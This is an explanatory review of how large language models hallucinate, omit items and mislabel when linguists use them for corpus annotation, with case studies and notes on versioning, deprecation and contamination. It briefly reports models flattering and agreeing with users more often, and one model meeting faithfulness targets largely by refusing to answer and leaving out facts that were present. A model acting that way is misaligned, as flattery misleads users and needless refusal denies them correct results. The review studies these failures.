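All of this is conjecture for linguistic categories. Kalai and colleagues did not test any, and nobody outside the companies can count how often a term appears in a closed model's training data. A linguist could test the effect of everyday meanings by keeping a category's definition and replacing its name with a neutral one, such as "Category 3".

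### Misreading the text in the prompt

How often a fact appeared in training can't explain why a model adds a word to a transcript in the prompt. Kalai and colleagues' general bound covers such errors because it applies to any kind of error, but it doesn't predict when they will occur.

In the researchers' one example of misreading, DeepSeek-V3 was asked how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK and answered "2" or "3" in ten separate trials. The researchers attribute this to a poor representation of the task, since the software splits the word into the tokens D, EEP, SEE and K and the model never receives separate letters. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that writes out intermediate steps before answering, spelled the word letter by letter and correctly counted one D. Tokenization could also cause errors when a linguist asks for character positions or spelling variants, but it does not explain why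 a model would produce a different word.

Stored knowledge is a more likely cause of such substitutions. *Context-Fidelity Boosting* (2026) points out that a supplied text may conflict with what a model learned in training. *Exploring Causal Effect of Social Bias on Faithfulness Hallucinations* (2025) lists three influences that earlier studies identified: irrelevant material in the prompt, the position of the key information, and "knowledge overshadowing", which can prevent a model from extracting information in the text.

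*When the Text Is Silent* (2026) tested this on annotation, using cases where the text didn't contain enough evidence for a label. GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash took "memory shortcuts", meaning they labelled from memory instead of from the text, and incentives made them do so more. A model that recognises a famous politician's speech might label a neutral sentence as critical because of what it has learned about the politician. Safeguards removed the shortcuts completely, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 showed none in ten comparisons. Of the 30 predictions the researchers specified in advance, 29 held on data they had set aside. This is good evidence that current commercial models can annotate from memory and that the problem is avoidable.

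### Why models answer without evidence

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) summarises interpretability studies that found internal features which activate when a model encounters an unfamiliar name. A mechanism should then stop the model from answering, but if it fails, the model fabricates an answer.

In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied the decision to answer in ten open-weight models. For each question, they took the highest raw score of any token that could begin an answer and subtracted the highest score of any token that could begin an abstention, such as "Insufficient evidence". A positive difference predicts that the model will answer, and this prediction matched what the models did in 97.6% of cases.

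The difference was usually lower for unanswerable questions than for answerable ones, so the missing information did affect the models. Yet it was positive for 27% of the unanswerable questions, and the share ranged from 11% for one Qwen model to 41% for one Gemma model.

To find out why, Nguyen and colleagues turned parts of each network up or down and identified those that affected whether the model answered or abstained, typically about 5% of the total. A model processes text in a series of layers. Parts in earlier layers made answering more likely, while parts in later layers made abstaining more likely, but their effect was often too weak to reverse the result. A small separate program that read the activity of these parts made the right decision 12.2 percentage points more often than the model itself. The network therefore contained information about whether to answer, but that information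 did not determine the output.

Some of the questions came with a passage that did not contain the answer, which is similar to asking for the evaluative words in a text that has none. But the experiments did not involve annotation. The main ones used small models of 3 to 14 billion weights, though the program also worked on models of up to 35 billion. If closed models work in the same way, a prompt that permits only labels would make hallucination more likely, because even a model that leans towards abstaining would have no permitted way to abstain.

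### Long texts, many lines and random sampling

*Not All Needles Are Found* (2026) tested whether models can find facts in long inputs and recognise when a fact is absent. Telling the models not to make anything up brought most of them close to perfect faithfulness. In complex cases, however, ChatGPT-5-mini achieved this largely by refusing to answer, and it also failed to report facts that were there. A linguist who tells a model to list only words that occur in the text might similarly find that it invents fewer words but leaves out some that do occur.

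It is less clear why ChatGPT returned roughly the same number of items for short and long TED talks. It may have failed to use the later parts of long transcripts, or it may have learned to write lists of a certain length. The TED study's results do not distinguish between these explanations.

When a prompt contains many concordance lines, the other lines are irrelevant to the one the model is labelling. This could explain why ChatGPT seemed to mix up lines about homosexuality and Islam, but the researchers did not test this explanation by sending the lines one at a time. GPT-5 made few errors when it labelled uses of *consider* 100 lines at a time, so large batches do not always cause problems.

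Random sampling can turn a small uncertainty into a fabricated quotation. Suppose a model is copying *I missed your birthday* and gives *forgot* a 2% chance after *I*. At temperature 1, it will write *forgot* about once in fifty attempts. It then continues from that mistake and may explain that the speaker is forgetful. Kalai and colleagues mention both randomness and this snowballing among the causes that earlier studies proposed. A lower temperature makes such errors rarer, unless the wrong word is the most likely one.

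Language models are still inconsistent, even on simple tasks. Google DeepMind's test *Humanity's First Exam* measures the share of easy questions that a model gets right every time. Rojas (2026) reports in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* that the best score is 92.4%.

### Do newer models hallucinate less?

The best models have improved quickly on factual questions. The testing company Artificial Analysis scores models from −100 to 100, rewarding right answers, penalising wrong ones and ignoring refusals. In November 2025, the leading models scored only slightly above zero (Artificial Analysis, 2025). A year later, Gemini 4 Carbon scored 54 on the company's *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, even though this version had dropped questions that had become too easy.

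The most knowledgeable model does not have the lowest hallucination rate, which Artificial Analysis defines as the share of wrong answers among all responses that are not fully correct. Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest rate, at 4%. Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, at 68%, but its net score of 46 implies that it answered about 22% of the questions wrongly, a hallucination rate of roughly two-thirds. The questions test what a model remembers, so a low rate does not show that it will quote a supplied text correctly.

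Reasoning has mixed effects on hallucination. It solved the letter-counting problem, but *AbstentionBench* (2025) found that reasoning models fail on unanswerable questions. Nguyen and colleagues conclude from several large evaluations that neither larger models nor longer reasoning reliably fixes this. *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (2026) found that small reasoning models were particularly prone to contradicting or going beyond a supplied text, more so in their reasoning than in their answers. For annotation, this suggests that a model can justify a correct label with unsound reasoning.

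Owen Queen of Stanford University and another researcher repeated the tests behind 50 widely cited quirks of language models on 20 models released between mid-2024 and late 2026. Gubailovsky (2026) reports in *AI models no longer invent references but flatter more and more*, a Russian news article, that nearly half of the quirks had practically vanished, after about 16 months on average. The newest models almost never invented references. But the tendency to agree with users had grown, which could matter if a prompt reveals what the linguist hopes to find.

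Published error rates lag behind these changes. *When Technology Outruns Science* (2026) examined 1,845 publications that compare language models and found that the median model was 15.6 months old when the results appeared online. Current models may therefore no longer have some of the weaknesses that a new paper reports, but about 60% of the quirks in the Stanford retest were still noticeable two years after researchers first described them.

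## Why do broad categories tolerate hallucination better than fine ones?

Many wrong fine-grained labels still fall within the right broad category. If ChatGPT labels the word *love* in a TED talk as DESIRE instead of AFFECTION, a linguist who counts emotions as a whole gets the same total, because both labels belong to the broad category Affect in Appraisal Theory. Broad categories don't help with words that the model made up or overlooked, though, and a scheme with only a few categories can still be hard to apply.

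### Errors that stay inside the parent category

In many annotation schemes, each fine label belongs to a broader parent category. Let *e* be the share of fine labels that are wrong, and let *r* be the share of those errors in which the wrong label and the right one have the same parent. If the linguist merges the fine labels by replacing each with its parent, these errors vanish and only the others remain:

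broad error rate = e(1 − r)

For example, a model might label 1,000 items and get 300 of the fine labels wrong, so e = 0.3. If 70% of those errors fall within the correct broad category, merging the fine categories corrects 210 of them and leaves 90. The broad error rate is 0.3 × (1 − 0.7) = 0.09, or 9%.

Merging never creates an error, because two identical labels always have the same parent. How many errors it removes depends on *r*. If the model confuses cheerfulness with affection, merging removes the error, because both are emotions. If it confuses affection with moral approval, the error remains, because the labels have different parents. If every error were like this, *r* would be 0 and the error rate would stay at 30%.

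Part of the accuracy gained by merging fine labels into broad ones is due to chance. If 24 fine labels are split evenly among three parents, seven of the 23 wrong labels for any item have the right parent, so about 30% of random errors would still be correct at the broad level. A model that guessed every label at random would be right 4% of the time at the fine level and 33% at the broad level. Cohen's kappa corrects for chance agreement and would be about zero at both levels, so a higher kappa after merging is better evidence of a real gain than higher accuracy.

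The formula applies when the linguist merges labels after annotation. If the prompt instead offers only the broad labels, the model might make different errors.

### Errors that merging cannot repair

ChatGPT listed *astounding* for a speaker who had not said it and gave it the fine label IMPACT. Replacing IMPACT with its parent category, Appreciation, does not correct the error, because the word is still not in the talk. A broader category also does not help when a model labels a neutral word as emotional, because no label at either level is right for that word.

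If *f* is the share of reported items that should not be there at all, the broad error rate becomes

f + (1 − f) · e(1 − r)

Suppose 100 of the 1,000 reported items are fabricated, and the other 900 have the same *e* and *r* as before. At the fine level, 270 of the 900 have wrong labels, for a total of 370 errors. Merging reduces the wrong labels to 81 and the total to 181. More than half of the remaining errors are fabricated items, and further merging cannot bring the total below 100.

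Omissions similarly limit recall at every level of the scheme. ChatGPT found only 26.7% of the evaluative items in the TED talks that the linguist checked for omissions, so its recall could not exceed that figure. According to Imamović and colleagues, it missed 230 cases of Appreciation, 159 of Judgement and 96 of Affect. Even a comparison of just these three categories would use only about a quarter of the evidence.

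Merging categories into broader ones repairs some invented labels but not others. ChatGPT labelled a question in an economics article "pointing forward", a shortened form of a real category that a linguist could easily restore. The labels "difficulty" and "ease" had no parent category in Appraisal Theory, so the three TED items given these labels did not fit the scheme even at its broadest level.

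### Fewer categories, larger units or less interpretation

People may call an annotation task coarse because it has few categories, because its units are large, such as sentences instead of words, or because its categories depend on visible features of the text and so require little interpretation. These properties often occur together, but not always. Sorting apologies into sincere and insincere takes only two categories but a great deal of interpretation. Part-of-speech tagging uses many categories and small units, but usually needs less interpretation.

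Labelling larger units, such as sentences instead of words, can make up for some omissions, which merging categories cannot do. Suppose a sentence contains three evaluative words and the model finds each with a probability of 26.7%, independently of the others. It will then find at least one in 1 − 0.733³ = 61% of such sentences. The model therefore correctly identifies most of these sentences as containing an evaluation, although it misses nearly three quarters of the evaluative words.

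Sentence labels also hide disagreements about where a span begins and ends, because two annotators who mark different parts of a sentence may still give it the same label. When Kasner and colleagues had models mark propaganda techniques in news articles, the experts' spans averaged 40 characters, while those of GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 averaged more than 90.

The drawback is that a single false item can give a whole sentence the wrong label. If the model marks one word in a neutral sentence as emotional, the sentence counts as emotional.

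### Three levels of Appraisal Theory

The TED study is a rare case in which researchers scored the same annotations at several levels. Imamović and colleagues asked ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-4 Turbo, to choose among the finest categories. They then measured how well its choices agreed with the linguist's at each level:

| Level | Example | Categories | Kappa | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
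| Broad | Judgement | 3 | 0.52 | 0.43 to 0.61 |
| Middle | Social sanction | 13 | 0.39 | 0.02 to 0.75 |
| Fine | Propriety | 24 | 0.34 | −0.10 to 0.78 |

Agreement seems to fall as the categories become finer, but these kappas alone can't establish that, because the intervals for the two lower levels are wide enough to include 0.52. The paper's commentary adds to the doubt by describing agreement as marginally better at the finest level than at the middle level, although the kappa at the finest level is lower.

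The raw counts are clearer. ChatGPT matched the linguist's finest label for 133 items, which is 37% of the 360 that the linguist accepted as evaluative. The paper does not state how many of the broad labels matched, but the kappa and the category totals allow an estimate:

| Category | ChatGPT | Linguist |
|---|---|---|
| Affect | 160 | 95 |
| Judgement | 89 | 101 |
| Appreciation | 108 | 164 |
| Invented labels | 3 | 0 |

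With these totals, the two annotators would agree on about 32% of the items by chance. A kappa of 0.52 implies that they agreed on about 68%. The error rate was therefore about 63% at the fine level and 32% at the broad level, so *r* was roughly one half. This estimate is approximate because it treats the researchers' weighted kappa as an ordinary one. Still, about half of the wrong fine labels seem to have had the right parent, which is more than chance would explain.

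The totals also show that the broad labels were far from reliable. ChatGPT labeled 68% more Affect (emotion) than the linguist and about a third less Appreciation. Affect was the most common category in ChatGPT's annotation but the least common in the linguist's. Imamović and colleagues describe the errors at this level as relatively random, which is hard to reconcile with such lopsided totals.

The prompt may have made ChatGPT more likely to choose emotion labels, because 14 of the 24 finest categories belong to Affect and only five to each of the other two broad categories. In a sample of its output, ChatGPT listed *biased* and *fallible* under Affect, with the labels DISPLEASURE and DISQUIET, although both adjectives normally describe a person's judgement or abilities, not a feeling.

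People also find the fine categories harder. In a study by Read, Hope and Carroll (2007), cited by Imamović and colleagues, human annotators applied Appraisal Theory to book reviews, and their agreement fell from a mean F-score of 0.698 at the broadest level to 0.395 at the finest. Part of this drop occurs because annotators match by chance less often at the finest level. F-scores don't correct for chance, so they can't be compared directly with the kappas above. In English and Spanish reviews, Mora and Lavid-López (2018) likewise found very high agreement on the main categories and much lower agreement on the finer ones.

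If two trained people often choose different fine labels for the same word, some of the 63% in ChatGPT's results will be reasonable disagreements, not hallucinations. Merging the fine labels removes both kinds of mismatch, and with a single human annotator we can't tell how much of the improvement comes from each.

### Question form and question function

The number of categories can't be the whole explanation. When Curry and colleagues used ChatGPT with GPT-4 to find questions in economics articles, they also asked it to classify each question in three ways. They checked the results for the 28 questions that both ChatGPT and the original study had identified:

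| Property | Categories | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 3 | 21 (75%) |
| Form | 6 | 24 (86%) |
| Function | 7 | 5 (18%) |

Form and function have almost the same number of categories, yet ChatGPT was nearly five times as accurate on form. With only 28 questions, the 95% confidence intervals are wide, roughly 69% to 94% for form and 8% to 36% for function, but they do not overlap.

The form of a question is mostly visible in its wording. A polar question asks for a yes or no and often begins with a verb such as *do* or *is*, while a content question usually has a word such as *why* or *what*. A question's function is what it does in the article, such as organising the text or creating a niche by pointing out a gap in earlier research. To identify the function, a reader has to work out why the author asked the question at that point.

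Interpretation may not account for the entire difference, because the prompt named the functions and cited the linguist Ken Hyland's framework but didn't define the functions. It didn't define the forms either, but *polar* and *indirect* are standard terms in many grammars. ChatGPT may have been guessing what "framing the discourse" meant. A prompt with definitions and examples could have tested this.

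A quarter of the labels for length were wrong, even though this property had the fewest categories and required no interpretation. ChatGPT put one 14-word question in the group for 16 to 25 words. Models that process tokens rather than words are weak at counting, while an ordinary program would have counted the words perfectly. The scheme also had no group for questions of exactly 15 or 26 words, since its groups were under 15 words, 16 to 25, and over 26.

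These percentages exclude the questions that ChatGPT missed. Of the 47 questions that the original study found, ChatGPT found and correctly classified 24 (51%) by form and 5 (11%) by function.

### Two, six and eighteen categories

Kasner and colleagues compared six models on three tasks with different numbers of categories. The models were GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, o3-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, and the open-weight models Llama 3.3 and DeepSeek-R1. In each task they marked spans and put them in categories:

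- Translation errors had two categories, major and minor.
- Errors in texts generated from data, such as weather reports, had six, including "contradictory" and "repetitive".
- Propaganda techniques had eighteen, including "loaded language" and "flag-waving".

The researchers calculated two versions of the F1 score, both of which give partial credit for overlapping spans. One ignores the category, and the other counts an overlap only if the category matches. The gap between them shows how much the models lost by choosing a different category from the human annotators. Averaged over the six models, the scores were:

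| Task | Categories | F1 ignoring category | F1 requiring category | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation errors | 2 | 0.16 | 0.10 | 61% |
| Errors in generated texts | 6 | 0.37 | 0.22 | 61% |
| Propaganda techniques | 18 | 0.25 | 0.08 | 34% |

The models lost the most with eighteen categories, as one would expect. But they kept the same share of their score with six categories as with two, and the two-category task had the lowest F1 when the category was ignored.

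That score is low partly because the models marked translation errors where professional translators saw none. The translators left about 70% of the translations unmarked, but GPT-4o left only 7% and Llama 3.3 only 6%. Merging "major" and "minor" into a single category would not resolve these disagreements, which are about whether there is an error at all.

The two categories were also hard to tell apart. GPT-4o and the translators agreed on the severity of 431 of the 735 spans that the researchers could pair up (59%), which gives a kappa of only 0.18. Whether an error seriously disrupts a text is a matter of interpretation, even when there are only two options.

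### Merging real annotations

The six-category task provides real data for trying out e(1 − r). Three of its categories concern accuracy ("contradictory", "not checkable" and "misleading"), two concern style ("incoherent" and "repetitive"), and the sixth is "other". Kasner and colleagues found that the models mostly confused the three accuracy categories with one another.

On average, a model and a human annotator had 1,120 paired spans and gave the same label to 673 of them, so they disagreed on 40%. In 329 of the 447 disagreements, both labels belonged to the same broader group, which makes *r* 0.74. If a researcher merged the categories into accuracy, style and other, only the remaining 118 disagreements would count, and the rate would fall from 40% to about 10.5%. These rates are close to the 30% and 9% in the invented example.

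However, kappa would also fall, from 0.21 to 0.16. The human annotators had labelled 1,027 of the 1,120 spans as accuracy errors, so a model that answered "accuracy" every time would agree with them on 92% of the spans. The models agreed on 89%. Of the 83 spans that people had marked as style errors, the models labelled only 15 as style. Merging the categories made the annotations look much better, mainly because nearly everything ended up in one large category.

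In the manual check of 216 annotations, the researchers judged 84 clearly wrong. In 27 of these, the model had marked a real problem or propaganda technique but put it in the wrong category. The other 57 were simply incorrect, so merging all the categories into one would fix only 27 of the 84, or about a third. The number of wrong-category errors was also almost the same in the task with six categories (13) as in the task with eighteen (14).

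On the generated texts, merging categories would have repaired most of the reasoning models' errors but few of the other models'. The three reasoning models (DeepSeek-R1, o3-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking) produced seven annotations with the wrong category and two that were incorrect outright. The other three models produced six of the first kind and 24 of the second. These numbers are small, and the propaganda task showed no such difference.

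### Narrow tasks that went well

Language models have done much better when linguists found the lines themselves and asked the model a narrow question about them. Morin and Marttinen Larsson checked GPT-5's work on *consider* and found that it had correctly separated judging uses from other uses in 1,442 of 1,453 lines (99.2%) and chosen the right variant in 1,406 of 1,428 (98.5%). Going from two categories to three barely changed accuracy, presumably because the three variants differ in visible words.

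Even on this task, GPT-5's performance dropped in preliminary tests when the researchers sent it batches of 200 lines, so they used batches of 100.

Annotating the Galician noun *pobo* requires more attention to meaning. It normally means "people", but under the influence of Spanish it can also mean "town" or "village". In *Large language models as first-pass filters for corpus annotation*, Míguez-Rego (2026) gave four Claude models 300 examples and asked them to keep those in which *pobo* might mean a settlement and discard the rest. Three linguists had labelled the same examples, and their majority decision served as the gold standard.

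Claude Opus 4.5 performed best when the researcher also gave it 100 solved examples. It kept all 37 relevant cases, a recall of 100%, and wrongly kept 11 others, so its precision was 37/48, or 77.1%. Míguez-Rego combined the two in an F2 score, which gives recall more weight than precision:

F2 = 5 · precision · recall / (4 · precision + recall)

The F2 score for Opus 4.5 is 5 × 0.771 / (4 × 0.771 + 1) = 0.944. Extra weight on recall makes sense for a filter, because a linguist will check the examples that the model keeps but never see those it discards. With this filter, the linguist would check only 48 of the 300 examples.

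The task's design made some errors harmless. The prompt defined three senses of *pobo*: a people with a shared culture, the common people as opposed to the government, and a settlement. The first two both led to "discard", so confusing them did not affect the result. Unclear cases counted as "keep", so the model did not have to resolve them. The linguists had a kappa of only 0.656 and agreed unanimously on 27 of the 37 cases to keep.

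The perfect recall may be slightly inflated, and a fresh sample would be a stricter test. Míguez-Rego refined the prompt until an earlier Claude model exceeded 95% recall against the linguists' majority decision, apparently on the same 300 examples, and used the most difficult ones to add further guidance.

GPT-4 did well with a more detailed scheme, which had labels for five parts of an apology. In Yu and colleagues' study, it labelled every part correctly in 92.7% of 1,000 lines, compared with 95.4% for a human coder. This shows that GPT-4 can succeed with more than two labels, but the researchers had defined the labels, included solved examples, and restricted the material to lines with the word *sorry*.

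In all three studies, a word search had selected the lines before the model saw them. For *consider* and *pobo*, the model only had to label each line, so it had little opportunity to invent or overlook items. In the TED study, ChatGPT had to find the evaluative words within the lines. The results therefore differ partly because the TED task required searching as opposed to just labelling, and not only because some categories were broader than others.

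### Four categories that were still too hard

A study of two German nouns shows that a few broad categories and ready-made examples are not enough. *Sache* and *Ding* both mean "thing" and can refer to almost anything. In *Bridging human and AI perspectives*, Arias-Arias and Martín-Cancela used only four categories: material things, intellectual things such as ideas, dynamic situations such as events, and static situations such as conditions. They avoided finer distinctions because these might reduce accuracy. Two linguists agreed on labels for 30 examples, each with the sentences before and after it.

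The researchers tested three closed models between April and June 2025:

| Model | F1 | Kappa with the gold standard |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 0.09 | −0.07 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.45 | 0.35 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 0.51 | 0.38 |

ChatGPT-4o did no better than chance. It overused the category of material things, assigning 11 dynamic situations to it. In one example, a sentence described a politician who abused his office for personal gain, and the next said that it had long been possible to sweep "such things" under the carpet. ChatGPT classified "such things" as material.

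The categories are broad, but the noun *thing* gives almost no clue to the right one. The annotator has to work out what the noun refers to, which may be in another sentence, and then decide which category that belongs to. The linguists also disagreed at first about some of the situations. Gemini and Claude both chose "static situation" for a sentence saying that private housing was hardly a municipality's *Sache* (responsibility). The gold standard had a different label, but the models' choice seems defensible.

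The models also skipped some examples, although the prompt specified which nouns to label. ChatGPT often failed to recognise *Dingen*, an inflected form of *Ding*, and Claude sometimes skipped set phrases such as *beschlossene Sache* ("a done deal"). The three models had only 21 labelled items in common. The exact scores mean little with so few examples, but the study still gives good reason not to choose a scheme by the number of its categories.

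### Older and newer models

These studies are harder to compare because their models differ in age. The poor results for fine categories in the TED talks and for question functions come from versions of GPT-4 available in 2023. The excellent results for *consider* come from GPT-5 in 2025, and those for *pobo* from Claude Opus 4.5 in December 2025. Some of the apparent advantage of narrow tasks may therefore come from the newer models. Comparisons within a study, such as form against function, avoid this problem because the model is the same.

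Newer models have improved on the narrow tasks. In a test on 50 apologies, GPT-3.5 labelled half the lines entirely correctly and GPT-4 labelled 84%. In an earlier study of *consider*, Morin and Marttinen Larsson reached just over 90% accuracy with Claude 3.5 Sonnet after correcting its mistakes over several rounds. GPT-5 did better without such corrections. When Míguez-Rego gave Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5 the same instructions for *pobo*, Sonnet 4 missed 14 relevant cases and Sonnet 4.5 missed 5.

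All these models are out of date. The strongest public models at the end of 2026 are Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4, and they would probably make fewer errors at every level. If *e* fell from 30% to 5% and *r* stayed at 0.7, the formula gives a broad error rate of 1.5% instead of 9%. Merging would still remove 70% of the wrong labels, but it would improve accuracy by only 3.5 percentage points instead of 21. For many studies, that would no longer justify giving up the finer categories.

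A better model might also change *r*. If it stopped making the obvious mistakes between parents but kept making the subtle ones within them, *r* would rise. Linguists can measure both quantities for their own scheme by labelling a sample of texts by hand and counting how many of the model's errors have the right parent.

### When a broad category is not enough

When a broad category is rare, a model can have a low overall error rate and still miss much of that category. Without solved examples, Claude Sonnet 4 labelled 286 of the 300 *pobo* examples correctly, or 95%. But all 14 errors were cases in which *pobo* might mean a settlement, so the model missed 38% of the examples that the linguist was looking for. Claude Opus 4.5 made twice as many errors under the same conditions but missed none of these examples, so it would have been the better choice.

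This problem could affect even the study of *consider*. An error rate of 1.5% amounts to about 650 errors among the 44,527 judging uses. That many errors hardly matter for the most common variant, *consider him intelligent*, but they could matter for *consider him to be intelligent*, which remained rare for two centuries and whose recent growth is one of the study's main findings.

Other research questions depend on the distinctions that merging categories removes. A linguist may want to know whether speakers praise politicians for their competence or their honesty. Appraisal Theory treats both as Judgement, so an accurate count of Judgements would not answer the question.

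Curry and colleagues ran into this problem with the forum about diabulimia. ChatGPT put *diabetes* and *diabulimia* together under "Medical and health conditions". This grouping is correct but of little use in a study of how people with diabetes talk about an eating disorder, and the original analysts had kept the two words apart. When the researchers asked ChatGPT to divide the group further, it put *diabetic* in a category of its own called "Patient identification". Forum members used the word to identify patients but also in other ways, which ChatGPT could not have known from a list of words.

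## What difference does it make that the model is closed?

A closed model limits how much a linguist can find out about an error, and it can make the study impossible to repeat. Withholding the weights does not cause the errors, since open-weight models hallucinate too. For example, an open-weight model produced the label "Zombies" for a German social media post.

Michaelov and colleagues describe three problems. The system behind a name can change or disappear (versioning), outsiders can't tell which part of the system produced an output (credit assignment), and the provider withholds information such as probabilities (information restriction). They write about research on language models, whereas a linguist usually wants to learn about texts. But their argument also applies to a linguist who checks a sample of labels and reports an error rate, because that rate is a claim about how the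 model behaves on texts nobody checked.

### Changes behind the same name

Suppose a linguist finds in March that a model mislabels 5% of sentences, then uses it in June to annotate a corpus. That error rate is informative only if the model has not changed in between. Michaelov and colleagues cite tests in which the accuracy of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 at recognising prime numbers varied by up to 60% between the March and June 2023 versions. Recognising primes is a task with two possible answers, like deciding whether a sentence contains an apology. An update that only makes the model prefer the other label in doubtful cases will still change the linguist's counts.

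Some model names are meant to refer to different models over time. OpenAI's *Changelog* shows that the company introduced the name *chat-latest* in May 2026 for whichever model ChatGPT currently uses, and had moved it to a newer model three times by October. OpenAI also altered two models with fixed names, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, without renaming them. Three days after their release, it corrected an error in how they processed images and advised affected users to repeat their evaluations. The correction probably did not affect text annotation.

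Dated model names help linguists report which version they used. A name such as *gpt-5.5-2026-04-23* should always refer to the same version, whereas a provider can redirect an undated name. In a list of model names from OpenAI, most models up to GPT-5.5 have a dated version, but GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 appear only without dates. The page *GPT-6 Astra* says that users can lock in a version, but the only one it lists is the undated *gpt-6-astra*. OpenAI may never change that model, but a linguist has no date to cite. *OLAF* (Imran and Zaman, 2026) points out that even a versioned name does not guarantee unchanged weights.

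To detect changes, Imran and Zaman recommend keeping 50 to 100 items that at least two experts have labelled with substantial agreement, such as a kappa of 0.6. The researcher reruns the model on these items whenever the version, prompt or settings change, and compares its agreement with the experts and how often it uses each label.

A set of 100 items gives only a rough error rate. Ten wrong labels are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 5% to 17%. Comparing the labels one by one across runs is a more sensitive way to detect a change in the system. If repeated runs in March differed on two items, and the same run in June differs from them on twelve, the system has probably changed, even if it makes as many errors as before.

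A linguist can also avoid the problem by hand-checking a random sample of the finished annotations instead of a sample from a trial run. The error rate then applies to those annotations, whatever the provider changed in the meantime.

### Models that disappear

Closed models also have short lives. Three that researchers used for annotation are about to become unavailable, according to OpenAI and Anthropic's *Model deprecations*:

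| Model | Annotated material | Announcement | Shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | *consider* in American English | June 11, 2026 | December 11, 2026 |
| GPT-4o | Propaganda techniques in news articles | October 14, 2026 | January 14, 2027 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Galician *pobo* | November 23, 2026 | January 22, 2027 |

OpenAI's policy is to give at least six months' notice before retiring a generally available model, but GPT-4o's users got three months. Anthropic gives an earliest possible retirement date for each model. For Claude Opus 4.1, that date was exactly a year after the one in the model's name. A linguist could easily need more than a year to annotate a corpus, write up the results and get them through peer review.

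Once the provider shuts the model down, nobody can rerun the study or extend it with the same annotator. A linguist who wanted to compare *consider* in British English with the American results would need another model, and any difference between the two varieties might come from the change of model. Specifying a dated version doesn't prevent this, because the provider retires dated versions too.

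Researchers may still be able to use a model after it is retired. OpenAI may sell dedicated computing capacity for a model it has shut down, though probably few linguists could afford it. Anthropic acknowledges that retirement deprives researchers of models for "ongoing and comparative studies". It has committed to preserving the weights and hopes to make past models public again. That would allow someone to repeat a study, but Anthropic has set no date.

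### Errors from hidden components

When a closed model returns a word that is not in the text, the error may not come from the language model itself. For example, Elephant in the Lab's *The invisible orchestrator* notes that ChatGPT 5 determines for itself whether to search the internet. Suppose a linguist pastes in the transcript of a talk, and the system finds a differently edited version online. If the model quotes from that version, the linguist will see altered text and may conclude that the model copies badly.

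Other components could produce other errors. A filter that removes offensive words, like the one Yu and colleagues encountered in Microsoft's Bing chatbot, would cause omissions in a study of insults. A hidden instruction to keep answers short might shorten a list of evaluative words. Michaelov and colleagues found that Anthropic was one of the few providers to publish any part of such instructions. Some chatbots also adapt to a user's past conversations, so two linguists who enter the same prompt on the same day may get different labels.

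A linguist can run an open-weight model on its own and see whether the error remains. A closed model's programming interface usually gives more control than its website, but not enough to separate all the parts of the system.

How much it matters that a model is closed depends on the claim. A linguist who only needs correct labels can test the whole product and ignore what is inside. Michaelov and colleagues accept such tests in principle if the version is stable. But the TED study cannot show that GPT-4 itself overlooked 485 evaluative items, because the researchers tested ChatGPT, a larger system built around the model. Not knowing which part of the system caused an error also makes it harder to fix, since rewording the prompt will not remove a filter.

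### Withheld probabilities

A linguist who can see that a model gives *we'll arrive by five o'clock* only a 60% chance of being a PREDICTION knows to check the sentence. Without the probability, the linguist sees only the label PREDICTION, as they would if the probability were 99%.

Some closed models report the probabilities of a few likely tokens. Michaelov and colleagues know of no closed model since GPT-3 and Jurassic-1, both now withdrawn, that reports the probability of every token or of any token the user chooses. A few probabilities are often enough for annotation, because most schemes have few labels. The loss is greater when a provider reports no probabilities.

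OpenAI now withholds token probabilities for some of its strongest models. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, users can obtain probabilities and set the temperature only when the model's reasoning is switched off. Reasoning can be switched off in GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but not in GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol. A linguist may therefore have to choose between a more capable model and one that provides probabilities for identifying doubtful labels. Repeated runs can partly replace the missing probabilities, but this costs more.

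Probabilities may also be unavailable when a linguist uses another safeguard, a fixed output format, which can prevent invented labels. In *GPT-5.1/5.2*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a developer reported that GPT-5.1 returned no probabilities when its output had to follow a fixed format, although GPT-4.1 did. This is a single report about an older model, and OpenAI may have changed the behaviour since.

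Access to probabilities does not solve the problem, even with an open-weight model, because a model can give a wrong label a high probability. A reasoning model may also choose a label in its intermediate steps, and the final label will then seem almost certain even if the choice was doubtful.

Users of a closed model also cannot see its internal states, the activity inside the network as it processes a text. Nguyen and colleagues' program uses this activity to determine whether a model should answer or abstain, so it could not run on a closed model. Researchers can try such methods on open-weight models without owning a powerful computer. Michaelov and colleagues point to publicly funded services in the United States and Europe that give researchers free access to the internal states of widely used open-weight models.

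### Gold standards in the training data

A high score against a gold standard can be misleading if the gold standard was in the model's training data, a problem called contamination. Linguists often publish annotated corpora online, and a model trained on one may reproduce memorized labels.

If *c* is the share of gold-standard items that the model has seen with their labels, then

measured accuracy = c · (accuracy on seen items) + (1 − c) · (accuracy on new items)

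For example, suppose half the items were in the model's training data, and the model labels 98% of those correctly but only 80% of the others. The measured accuracy is 0.5 × 98% + 0.5 × 80% = 89%. On a new corpus, accuracy would be about 80%, so the model would make nearly twice as many errors as the linguist expects. Users of a closed model don't know what share of the items was in the training data, so they cannot correct for it.

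Open weights don't reveal *c* either, because they are numbers and don't list the training texts. To find *c*, a linguist needs a model whose developers also published the training data. Michaelov and colleagues name Pythia, OLMo and SmolLM, but these are probably weaker annotators than the leading models. Michaelov and colleagues also mention that some companies train models on what users type. A linguist who pastes a gold standard into a chatbot might therefore contaminate the next version.

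Using new material partly solves the problem. OpenAI gives April 30, 2026 as the knowledge cutoff of GPT-6 Astra, the date up to which its training data should extend, so texts written after that are unlikely to be in the data. Someone who studies eighteenth-century letters can't use newer texts, but can label some letters afresh and keep the labels private until the study is finished, so that the training data may include the letters but not the new labels.

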